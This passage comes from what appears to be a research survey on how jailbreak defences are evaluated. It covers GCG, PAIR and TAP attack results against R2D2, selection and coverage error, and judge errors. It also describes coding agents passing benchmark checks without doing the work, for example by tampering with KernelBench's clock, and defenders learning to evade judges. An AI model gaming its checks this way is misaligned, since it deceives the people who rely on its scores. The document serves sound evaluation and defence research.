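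Mixing attack images computed on other, fixed networks into the training data worked better, because the network being trained cannot weaken those images. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. Attackers with full access to the network still did about as well as before if they used several steps or a random first step.

### Catastrophic overfitting

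This kind of failure can appear within a few minutes of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained networks to classify small photographs under one-step attacks, then tested them with a 50-step search from ten random starting points. When the training attack always started from the unaltered image, the network classified 85.18% of ordinary photographs correctly but 0.00% under the 50-step search. When it started from a random point near the image, accuracy under the search was 44.01%.

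The team called the collapse catastrophic overfitting. A fairly robust network loses all its resistance to the stronger search within a couple of passes through the training data. This probably happens because a one-step attack from a fixed start changes each pixel by either the full permitted amount or nothing, so the network learns to resist only those values and remains vulnerable to changes in between.

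*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which, around the 13th pass, accuracy under a ten-step search suddenly dropped while accuracy under the one-step training attack jumped. A developer who watched only the training attack would have mistaken this collapse for a large improvement.

Starting from random points delays the problem but does not remove it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that such training works only for a limited number of passes, and in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) the accuracy under attack of a network trained this way fell to zero after about the 70th pass. Developers can detect the collapse with little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step search on a single batch of images after each pass and stopped training when accuracy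 dropped. In the setup that had otherwise ended at zero, this kept accuracy under attack at 38.86%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 71.14%.

Most of the training could use the one-step attack instead of the stronger search, as long as the result was checked with a different attack.

### R2D2, a language model trained against GCG

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest parallel in language models, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which was trained against the GCG suffix search. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, too long to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and continued to improve them as the model changed. At each of 500 training steps, it improved eight prompts from the pool with five steps of GCG, then updated the model. Every 50 steps, it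 replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Each place in the pool received about 110 GCG steps on average over the run.

The training loss had three parts:

L_total = −log(1 − P(target | x)) − log P(refusal | x) + L_chat.

Here x is an attack prompt and "target" is the agreeing opening that GCG tries to produce. The first term makes that opening less likely, which works directly against GCG's score. The second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and L_chat keeps the model useful in ordinary conversation.

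Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base model. The table also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developers gave conventional safety training. ASR is the share of finished attack prompts that got the model to attempt the harmful task or, for copyright goals, to reproduce the protected text.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
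| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffixes transferred from other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 looks about six times as robust as Llama 2 under GCG, but it is more than six times as vulnerable as Llama 2 under TAP. The contrast is even sharper on the benchmark's standard goals, which exclude copyright and goals that come with extra context. GCG succeeded on none of these, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%. A developer who trained and tested only with GCG would have thought the problem was solved.

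These figures alone don't show that R2D2 masks its gradients. GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, but either masking or real resistance to suffixes could cause that. If working suffixes still existed and GCG merely couldn't find them, some of those found on other models might have worked, but none did. R2D2 probably learned to resist suffixes but remained vulnerable to the rewritten requests that PAIR and TAP produce, which GCG never tries. *HarmBench* gives a similar explanation and suggests training against several different attacks.

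The training did help. R2D2's attack success rate was lower than Zephyr's under every attack, and its average was the third lowest of all the models tested. But the improvement over Zephyr was only 10.8 points on PAIR and 5.7 points on TAP.

### When the attacker model gives up

PAIR and TAP don't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect them, but they still need scores that differ between attempts. If a defence answers every attempt with the same refusal, all the scores may be equal, and the search then can't tell which attempts to build on. Reinforcement learning can stall in the same way, as it nearly did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel.

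An attack can also fail because the attacker model refuses to write the jailbreak, as most chat models have safety training. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states that ordinary models refuse about 85% of such requests, but gives no measurement behind this figure. If the software counts those refusals as failed attacks, the results will overstate the target's resistance to jailbreaks.

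Attacker refusals can greatly lower the measured success rate. Suppose each real attack has a 20% chance of success and the budget is 20 attempts per goal. With a willing attacker, at least one attempt succeeds on 1 − 0.8^20 of goals, or 99%. If the attacker refuses 85% of the time, each attempt has only a 3% chance, and the rate against the same target falls to 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. Real refusals are probably more common for the most dangerous goals, which would make a model look safest on the goals where a failure would matter most.

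Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues therefore trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks. It held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each, one for every combination of five goals and three targets. It succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, and each refusal used up a round. The team warns that this prevents a direct comparison between Gemini's result and Claude's. One conversation per combination is also too few to rank the models.

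In trial runs of 30 rounds, the trained attacker also gradually dropped its goal and copied the target's friendly tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. The team attributes this to training on single messages, which had not prepared the attacker for long conversations. For the main test, the team shortened the conversations and told the attacker to stay on its goal, which reduced the drift but did not end it.

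In the paper's conversations without a jailbreak, the targets' responses settled into refusals or near-refusals by rounds 6 to 10. The team suggests that the models had recognised the persistent attack and hardened against it. But an attacker that drifted into sending harmless messages could produce the same pattern, because the replies would contain nothing harmful to score. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the attacker's later messages were still attacks. Evaluators should count valid attacks separately from attempts, and treat a goal on which the attacker always refused as untested.

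### Checking whether a search has failed

An evaluator who gets a low ASR can run several checks on the search. Each one excludes a particular explanation for the low figure.

| Check | What a clean result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget several times over | The search stopped too early | The search is stuck and more steps won't help |
| Start from many different points | One unlucky start | All the starts are far from the weakness |
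| Send attacks that beat other models | The search missed attacks that work on many models | Weaknesses peculiar to this model |
| Run a search that needs no gradients | Misleading gradients hid an easy attack | Inputs that neither search would try |
| Plant a weakness | Faulty software, a refusing attacker or a judge that misses successes | Real weaknesses that are harder to find |
| Give the attacker more power | The search cannot use extra access | Weaknesses too hard to find with the original access |

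The easiest check is to run the search with a larger budget. If the share of broken goals is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported ASR is too low. If the share has levelled off, the search may have found everything it can reach, or it may be stuck like the gradient search at x = 0.

New starting points help with a stuck search. For a language model, these can be different opening prompts, framings of the request or random seeds. On one of Wong and colleagues' networks for larger photographs, accuracy under attack was 43.46% with one random start and 43.43% with ten, so the first result did not depend on a bad start. If the attacker model has learned only one trick, as AdvGRPO's attackers nearly did, new seeds are less useful and the evaluator needs a different attacker.

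Attacks transferred from other networks revealed weaknesses in both thermometer encoding and the network that Tramèr's team studied, doing more damage than attacks computed on the defended network itself. Transferred suffixes do no more damage to R2D2 than suffixes computed on it, but TAP, which uses no gradients, succeeds against it about eleven times as often as the gradient-based GCG.

For images, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a simple gradient-free test, such as trying 100,000 random changes. If random guesses succeed where a gradient search finds nothing, the gradient search is broken. Random strings of tokens are unlikely to form a persuasive request, so evaluators of language models need something like PAIR or TAP instead. A poor result may also come from bad settings, since *Claudini*'s agents gained a lot by retuning and recombining old attacks.

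The evaluator plants a weakness by making a copy of the defence with a hole in it, for example by removing one rule from a filter or training the model to comply when a request has a particular harmless-looking feature. The people running the search don't know what the hole is. If the search can't find it within the normal budget, its failure on the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. The simplest version of this test is to remove the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack fails that version on GPT-5 Mini, where it scored 0% with no defence.

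Planted weaknesses also give a rough idea of how much to trust an empty result. Suppose a search finds six out of ten, and a real weakness would be equally hard to find. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a real weakness should still put it at

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

after the search finds nothing. If the search found nine of the ten, the figure would be 9%. The calculation is only as good as the assumption that real weaknesses resemble the planted ones, and evaluators can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

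The last check is whether the ASR rises with the attacker's power. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace the whole image, so the attack should always succeed. One of the nine 2018 papers described a detector for altered images that was not intended as a defence. Its designers attacked it with no limit on the changes and had 0% success, which should have suggested that the search was stuck. Athalye and his co-authors then made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without using any knowledge of the detector. The detector accepted 97% of these as normal, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%.

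A language model has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel, but an evaluator can increase the attacker's power in steps. The attacker might first get more queries, then the filter's confidence scores, then the model's weights, and finally control of the system prompt. By the last step, the attack should nearly always succeed. If the ASR stays at 3% throughout, the search probably isn't using the added access. More access can make some searches worse, as when GCG follows misleading gradients, so at every step the evaluator should also run the searches that worked with less access.

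### Why passing every check is not proof

A developer who claims that a defence is secure has to show that no input breaks it. Every check above compares one search with another or with a known weakness, so a defence can pass them all and still have a weakness that none of the searches reach. Athalye and his co-authors acknowledge that their warning signs may not catch every case of masked gradients.

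For very small networks, a program can calculate whether any successful attack exists. Wong and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits, using a method that checks all permitted changes to an image instead of searching for a bad one. When each pixel could change by at most a tenth of its range, the network's accuracy was 97.53% under a strong search with 50 steps and ten random starts, and 96.8% under the exact calculation. The search had therefore missed successful attacks on about 0.7% of the images. When the limit was three tenths, the calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time.

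An automated search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can take about 10^90 forms, and most jailbreaks written in ordinary language are longer than 20 tokens.

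## When one search both guides the defence and grades it

An automated search tries only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so its results depend heavily on which kinds of attack it tries most. In a closed loop, the developer uses those results both to revise the defence and to report its strength. This can make the reported attack success rate (ASR) too low in two ways. Selection error occurs when the developer tests several versions on a limited number of goals and keeps the one with the lowest ASR, which is low partly by luck. Coverage error occurs when the test includes only the kind of attack that the developer built the defence to stop.

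### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a defence, each with a true ASR of 10% per goal, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 goals. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Let X be the number of goals broken on one version. The lowest of the 20 counts is above k only if all 20 are, so its expected value is

P(X > 0)^20 + P(X > 1)^20 + P(X > 2)^20 + …,

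which comes to 4.8. A developer who reports the best version's score will therefore, on average, claim an ASR of about 5% for a defence that fails twice as often. On fresh goals the expected result is 10% again, because only luck had set that version apart. Larger samples shrink the error. With 1,000 goals per version, the lowest score would average about 8%.

Developers usually test every version on the same goals. If the sample happens to contain many hard goals, all 20 versions look better than they are, whichever one the developer chooses. Choosing the lowest score adds error only to the extent that chance affects the versions differently. If three quarters of the variance in the scores comes from the shared draw of goals, the lowest score averages about 7% instead of 5%. If all the versions fail on exactly the same goals, choosing between them adds no error, although their common score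 may still be a few points off. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this kind of similarity as one reason why heavily reused image tests have misled researchers so little.

But a shared test set also lets the developer see which goals failed and write patches for them. A version patched for the ten goals that failed could fail on none of the same 100 goals and still fail on nearly 10% of new ones. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis because the choice of each new analysis depends on earlier results from the same data.

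### What repeated testing gives away

If the developer fixes all the versions before testing any of them, even a very large number does little harm. For k versions and n goals, a standard bound gives

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

To be 95% confident that the scores of 20 versions are all within 5 points of the truth, a developer needs about 1,340 goals. For 1,000 versions, about 2,120 goals are enough. The bound behind these figures no longer applies once the results for one version influence the design of the next.

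*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which adaptive testing produced a large error. The simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept only attributes whose chance correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest in a voting classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The analyst had used those examples only to check which attributes to keep, much as a developer might keep only filter rules that lower the ASR on a held-out set of goals.

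Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, makes the held-out set reusable by limiting what the analyst learns from it. Applied to a defence, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a version, and the algorithm computes its ASR on the development goals and on the hidden held-out goals.
2. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the development score. It adds some random noise to the comparison, so that the developer can't work out exactly where the cut-off lies.
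3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the simulation, with a cut-off of 4 percentage points, this kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set.

Suppose a test has probability β of badly misjudging a version designed without any feedback. If the earlier feedback could have taken N different forms, the probability of badly misjudging a version designed after seeing it is at most N × β. Ten rounds of pass-or-fail feedback can take 2^10 forms, or 1,024. Ten exact scores on 100 goals can take 101^10 forms, or about 10^20. If the developer also sees which goals failed in each round, the number is 2^1000. This is a worst-case bound, and real developers exploit feedback much less efficiently, but it shows why withholding detail protects a test.

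A developer is unlikely to use Thresholdout on jailbreaks. Taken literally, its proof requires more than a million held-out goals to guarantee the scores of 20 versions to within 10 points, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation and say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. With the 40 to 100 goals typical of jailbreak tests, random error is already several points, and the noise Thresholdout adds would hide most real improvements. A simpler option is to tell the people revising the defence only whether a version passed on the held-out goals.

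In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Their algorithm publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin and rounding step of 5 points, five versions with measured ASRs of 20%, 18%, 22%, 16% and 14% would receive 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15%. This keeps the developer from seeing small changes, which are mostly noise.

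Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder by attacking it. In the basic attack, a contestant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that do better than chance on the leaderboard, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard the combined entry looks much better than chance, though it is no better than a coin flip on other data. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n test examples. The Ladder's error grows at most as (log k / n)^(1/3), and in their experiments a version of the attack modified to work better against the Ladder produced only a small bias. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. A developer using the Ladder would not learn from it that a revision had made the defence worse, and would have to use the development goals to find regressions.

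### Years of reuse on ImageNet

These results show how badly reuse can mislead, but the usual harm may be far smaller. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured the harm from reuse on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about ten years to compare image classifiers. They repeated the original procedures to build new test sets, then ran models from that decade on them.

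Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed. The model that came first on the old ImageNet test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one with 72.2%, and AlexNet was 64th on both. On ImageNet the relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each extra point on the old test came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If later models had only become better fitted to the old test, their gains would have been smaller on the new images.

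Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet's original builders and Recht's team had both paid crowd workers to pick out images that matched a label. The team built three versions of the new test, which differed in how often workers had picked the images. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the old test to 2.1 points above it, although all three versions consisted of correctly labelled photographs from the same source. The team could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, since that would not change the models' ranking.

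*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than 100 competitions on the site Kaggle, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated use of the public leaderboard. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for a model's best settings and found no harm from over-tuning to the validation data in about 60% of runs. Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that analysts who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

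### Whether the finding holds against an attacker

Developers of jailbreak defences have more reason to worry, partly because jailbreak tests are much smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 examples. If 20 equally good versions were each tested on a separate sample of that size, selection error would be about half a point, compared with 5 points for samples of 100.

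A closed loop also gives developers more detailed feedback than image researchers had. Image researchers mostly got back an accuracy figure, and they trained their models on other images. In a closed loop, the developer reads the successful attacks and patches the weaknesses behind them, or trains the model directly on those attacks, which is closer to training on the test set than to choosing a model by its score.

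The biggest difference is who chooses the inputs. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from the same sources as the old ones, without selecting any to fool a particular model. An attacker looks for whatever each defence handles worst, so the inputs change with the defence. For example, the ranking of R2D2 and Llama 2 reversed when the attack changed from GCG to TAP. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes two comparisons, one with 19 attacks and nine defences and the other with nine of each, and no defence came out best overall in either.

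*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, is an intermediate case. Classifiers that withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 also tended to withstand them on variations of it, such as images from other sources. A ranking can therefore hold for new inputs even under attack, as long as the attack stays within the same limits. RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of searches, but the ranking's organisers also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for particular classifiers, so that a defence can't keep its place just by being tuned to AutoAttack.

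So the ImageNet finding gives some reassurance about reusing goals, though less when the sample is small or the feedback is detailed. It offers little evidence about kinds of attack that the test left out.

### A defence that improves against one kind of attack

A hypothetical defence and two families of attack illustrate how large coverage error can be. Family A appends optimised suffixes to requests, and family B rewrites requests in ordinary language. The developer searches for successful attacks using only family A, patches the defence against those found, and then searches with family A again.

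| Attack family | ASR before revision | ASR after revision |
|---|---|---|
| A, used in development | 40% | 2% |
| B, never run by the developer | 45% | 41% |

To avoid selection error, the developer then runs A on new goals and gets 2% again. Increasing the sample from 100 goals to 1,000 narrows the 95% confidence interval from roughly 1–7% to 1–3%, so the developer becomes more certain of a figure that leaves out the main weakness.

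An attacker who can use both families breaks between 41% and 43% of goals after the revision. Before it, the share was between 45% and 85%, depending on how many goals both families broke. The revision has barely helped against this attacker if B also broke every goal that A broke, but it has roughly halved the attacker's success if the two broke entirely different goals. The developer can find out how much it helped only by running B on both versions.

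This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists it among critics' objections to benchmarks. Before the revision, family A's ASR was 5 points from B's, so it was a fair guide to the invented defence's weakness. The developer then worked to lower A's ASR alone, and the gap grew to 39 points. This can happen without cheating, because any revision that specifically disrupts A will look better by this measure than one that helps moderately against all attacks.

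### What a developer can hold out

Held-out goals are the easiest to arrange. They show whether a patch covers only the requests in the development set, and whether the attack search has also overfitted to those requests. In *Claudini*, for example, automatic tuning of older attacks kept lowering the loss on training targets after progress on held-out targets had stalled. But a large set of prompts may contain few goals. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, found that the prompts in one released suffix attack all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so a detector could pass that test by recognising the request. The study therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests in the same attack format, and also tested the requests without the suffix.

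Holding out an attack family directly addresses coverage error. A common design is to train the defence several times, each time leaving out a different family and testing on it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this for AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.9% to 100% of attacks from each of four held-out families, with no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate one piece of text to another. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when also trained on GCG suffixes and jailbreaks written by people. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

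These results are encouraging, but how much they prove depends on how different the families are. Four tools for extracting hidden instructions may produce similar requests, and an average over several attacks can hide a bad result on one. AdvGuard's test also used a fixed collection of prompts. A harder test would run a search from the family left out against the finished defence.

When a test holds out whole groups of prompts, the groups need to be separate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, leaving each out of training in turn. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If a developer split each dataset at random between training and testing, a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Leaving out whole datasets removes that shortcut, but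 related datasets have to be left out together. The study therefore merged two that came from password-guarding games with identical system prompts.

The judge can also be replaced for the final test. If the same model provides the rewards in training and judges the final test, a defence that has learned to get harmful answers past it will pass. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judging methods with human labels and warns that one method may reject a response that another counts as a success. A developer who uses a new judge for the final test should therefore also apply it to earlier versions of the defence. Otherwise, a difference in strictness between the judges will look like a change in the defence.

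For agents, developers can also hold out an environment, keeping all its tools and data out of training and running a full attack search there at the end. An assistant trained to ignore instructions planted in emails may still follow them in a calendar entry or a chat. CAISI tested attacks in a similar way, trying injections written for one AgentDojo environment in the other three.

Human testers can vary the goals, methods and wording all at once, and in the contest that Nasr and colleagues describe, they broke scenarios that the automated search had missed. To provide a held-out test, they should not have seen what the developer's search found, since they might otherwise start from the same ideas. Human testers are expensive and learn from one test to the next, so developers can't use them for every version of a defence.

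### An attacker tested on unfamiliar goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) held out both the test goals and the measure of success from training. They wanted an attacker model that could pursue a goal described in plain language, even if it had never trained on that goal and no reliable judge for it existed during training. Holding out both would also suit tests of a defence.

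The attacker started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for recognising success. Qwen3-8B received a goal with one example and one disguise, wrote an attack, and sent it to a target model. A judge model applied the rubric to the target's answer. The team trained the attacker with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

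Training used 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive text such as insults, threats and slurs. For the final test, the team chose six goals about software: malware, code that exploits a templating tool, control characters that can interfere with a user's terminal, and references to nonexistent software packages for each of three programming languages. The team measured success on these goals with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The detectors are mostly fixed rules and text patterns, and the attacker had never received a reward from them.

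| Attacker | ASR on training goals, judged by rubric | ASR on new goals, judged by garak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained model with the best validation score | 85% | 29.35% |

Training raised the attacker's ASR by 51 points on goals like those it had practised and by 8.5 points on the new ones. Testing only on familiar goals would therefore make the attacker look far more capable than it is on new ones. Some skill did transfer, even though insults have little in common with imaginary software packages.

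The two columns differ in both goals and judge, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. The untrained attacker also did worse in the second column, which suggests the new goals were harder or the detectors stricter. Padmakumar and colleagues could separate the two causes by also scoring the new goals with rubrics and, where detectors exist, the old goals with garak. They also report that, for some of the new goals, the step that generated examples changed the goal so much that garak was testing for something else, and both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero.

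Selection error appears here as well. The team chose its best model by its score on 100 validation prompts for the training goals. Another model, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8% on the new goals, so the chosen model was not the one that generalised best. If the team switched to that model because of this result, the new goals would have helped to choose it, and 37.8% would no longer be a clean estimate. The 29,400 test prompts also come from only six goals, so one unusual goal could move the average a lot. Training length showed a similar mismatch between the training goals and the new ones. Three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

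The team also tried using a garak detector directly as the reward, for one goal at a time. This typically produced simpler attacks, and the attacker more often satisfied the detector without doing what the team intended. If the team had then graded those attackers with the same detector, such cases would have counted as successes.

### The cost of keeping a strong attack back

A held-out attack gives a more reliable score only while the developer doesn't train on it, which may leave the defence weaker. In the invented example, suppose training on family B would lower its ASR from 41% to 10%. A developer who keeps B for testing and releases the defence anyway leaves users exposed to an attack that training could have mostly stopped.

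Whether it is acceptable to hold an attack back from training to use as a test depends largely on who else has it. If the attack is public, attackers can already use it, so training on it should come first. An attack that the developer's own team has just invented is a better one to hold back, at least for a single test, although outsiders may discover it independently.

The developer can also test with an attack first and train on it afterwards. Suppose version 1 trained only on family A, and the first test with B gives an ASR of 41%. The developer records that figure, then trains version 2 on both A and B. The ASR under B falls to 10%, but B is no longer held out, so the next test needs a new family, C. As with a redesigned search, the developer should run C on both versions. If C succeeds on 38% of goals against version 1 and 30% against version 2, the revision has lowered the ASR by 8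 points under an attack that neither version trained on.

This uses up one family of attack per round, and new families are scarce. Counting a reworded version of B as a new family would bring back the coverage error. A developer with several families can instead train several copies of the defence, each with a different family left out, and test each copy on the family it didn't see. The developer then releases another copy trained on every family. With five families, this takes six training runs. The scores measure how well the training method prepares a defence for unfamiliar attacks, not how well the released copy handles them, because the developer has no unfamiliar family left to test that copy on.

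A steady supply of new attacks doesn't ensure steady progress. Researchers have proposed benchmarks that alternate between training models and collecting inputs that fool them, which is close to testing first and training afterwards. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's researchers proved mathematically that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

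## Scoring errors that mislead both sides of the loop

Even when developers hold out goals, attack methods and environments, every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a judge to decide which attacks worked. A judge can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless response as a successful attack, or miss a harmful response. A closed loop amplifies both errors because the judge's verdicts determine what each side keeps. The attack search keeps any input that triggers a false alarm, as if it were a real jailbreak. The developer keeps any revision that lowers the ASR, including one that only makes harmful answers harder for the judge to recognise. After many rounds, the attacker may specialise in triggering false alarms and the defender in producing harmful answers that the judge misses.

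### How small error rates add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and an attack search draws 100 responses per goal from a defence that never fails. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a goal is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of responses, independently of one another, and an evaluator counts a goal as broken after a single flag, a perfect defence would have a reported per-goal ASR of 87% with 100 responses per goal. With 10 responses per goal, the ASR would be 18%, so the same judge makes attacks with larger budgets look stronger. Real errors tend to cluster, which can lower the false ASR. If the judge always errs on two goals in every hundred and never on the rest, the false ASR stays at 2%. But a search can also learn to trigger clustered errors. If the judge flags any refusal that quotes the request,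 a search that discovers this can get a false alarm on nearly every goal.

The judge's flags also become less reliable as the defence improves. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones. If 40% of the responses from version 1 of the defence are harmful, the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is 97%. If only 1% of the responses from version 5 are harmful, its precision falls to 31%, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer who checked the judge by hand only on version 1 would therefore greatly overestimate its precision on version 5.

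*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds this problem in published attacks. Under Best-of-N, an attack that sends many random variations of a prompt, a single flagged response is very weak evidence of a real jailbreak. Correcting for the judge's precision lowered the ASR of several attacks considerably. The paper advises evaluators to collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 31% chance of being right, an evaluator would need eight flags to be about 95% sure that at least one was real.

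Harmful responses that the judge misses can distort the results even more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a classifier trained to detect harmful content with three general chat models prompted to grade responses. The classifier had 83.5% precision and 97.4% recall. The chat models had similar or better precision, at 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. If 40 of 100 responses were harmful, the chat model with the lowest recall would find two or three of them, and the one with the highest would find 26. Gao recommends correcting ASRs for precision, but that removes only the false alarms, so a defence graded by the judge with 6% recall would still look nearly perfect.

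### How attackers and defenders game the judge

Reinforcement learning can find a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a chosen term, and the score measured the probability the model assigned to that term. The attacker could choose both the term and the text around it, and it learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The resulting high score was little evidence about StruQ's robustness. The team checked all its attacks by hand for such tricks, and recommends reading the attacker's output as well as watching the score.

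Their contest for human attackers had a similar problem. AgentDojo's software sometimes misjudged whether a submission had succeeded, so human judges ruled on appeals. Appeals mainly correct successful attacks that were scored as failures, since contestants have little reason to challenge an error in their favour.

AdvGame's judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that attackers could manipulate language-model judges under both methods, though how easily depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. Gao also used attacks to reverse judges' verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversals and found that the harmful content was still there in all of them.

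In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, AdvGRPO adds fixed rules to the scores from its GPT-4.1 judge. The defender's reward is zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the response are non-Latin. Without this rule, a defender might learn to evade the judge by switching languages. Another rule scores the attacker's prompt zero if it contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. These usually mean the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself, a common failure when it trains on longer conversations.

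Persuasive wording doesn't affect a fixed rule, but each rule catches only a trick that somebody has already noticed. A defender that switched to French, for example, would pass the alphabet check. AdvGRPO's reward formula, a × (c + d) / 200, can also produce false alarms. A response that closely follows the request (a = 8) in great detail (d = 9) but contains nothing harmful (c = 0) still earns the attacker 0.36. A long thriller scene about identity theft with no usable instructions might get this score, and the defender would lose the same amount for writing it.

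### Attacking and repairing the scoring program

Developers can also look for the judge's errors by running an attack search against it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this for benchmarks of coding agents, where a program usually decides whether the agent has completed its task. Of the 1,968 tasks they tested, an agent could pass 323 (16%) without doing the work. In KernelBench, for example, agents write fast code for graphics processors and the program measures its speed. An agent could tamper with the clock so that any code appeared infinitely fast.

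The repair loop uses three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the check without solving the task. It has up to three attempts per round and can read its earlier failures.
2. A fixer reads the successful hack and edits the scoring program to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the edit and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a round or the rounds run out. Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. Because this model is fairly weak, Zhong and colleagues compensated by letting the hacker read the scoring program's code, which an agent taking the benchmark wouldn't see. They also let fixers working on different tasks share their repairs. They then tested the repaired program against attacks from two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which had not seen the code. Each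 model made 49 attempts. The last two columns show the share of honest solutions that the program accepted.

| KernelBench scoring program | Gemini ASR | Opus ASR | Gemini's honest solutions accepted | Opus's honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Repaired without code access or sharing | 20% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Repaired with both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
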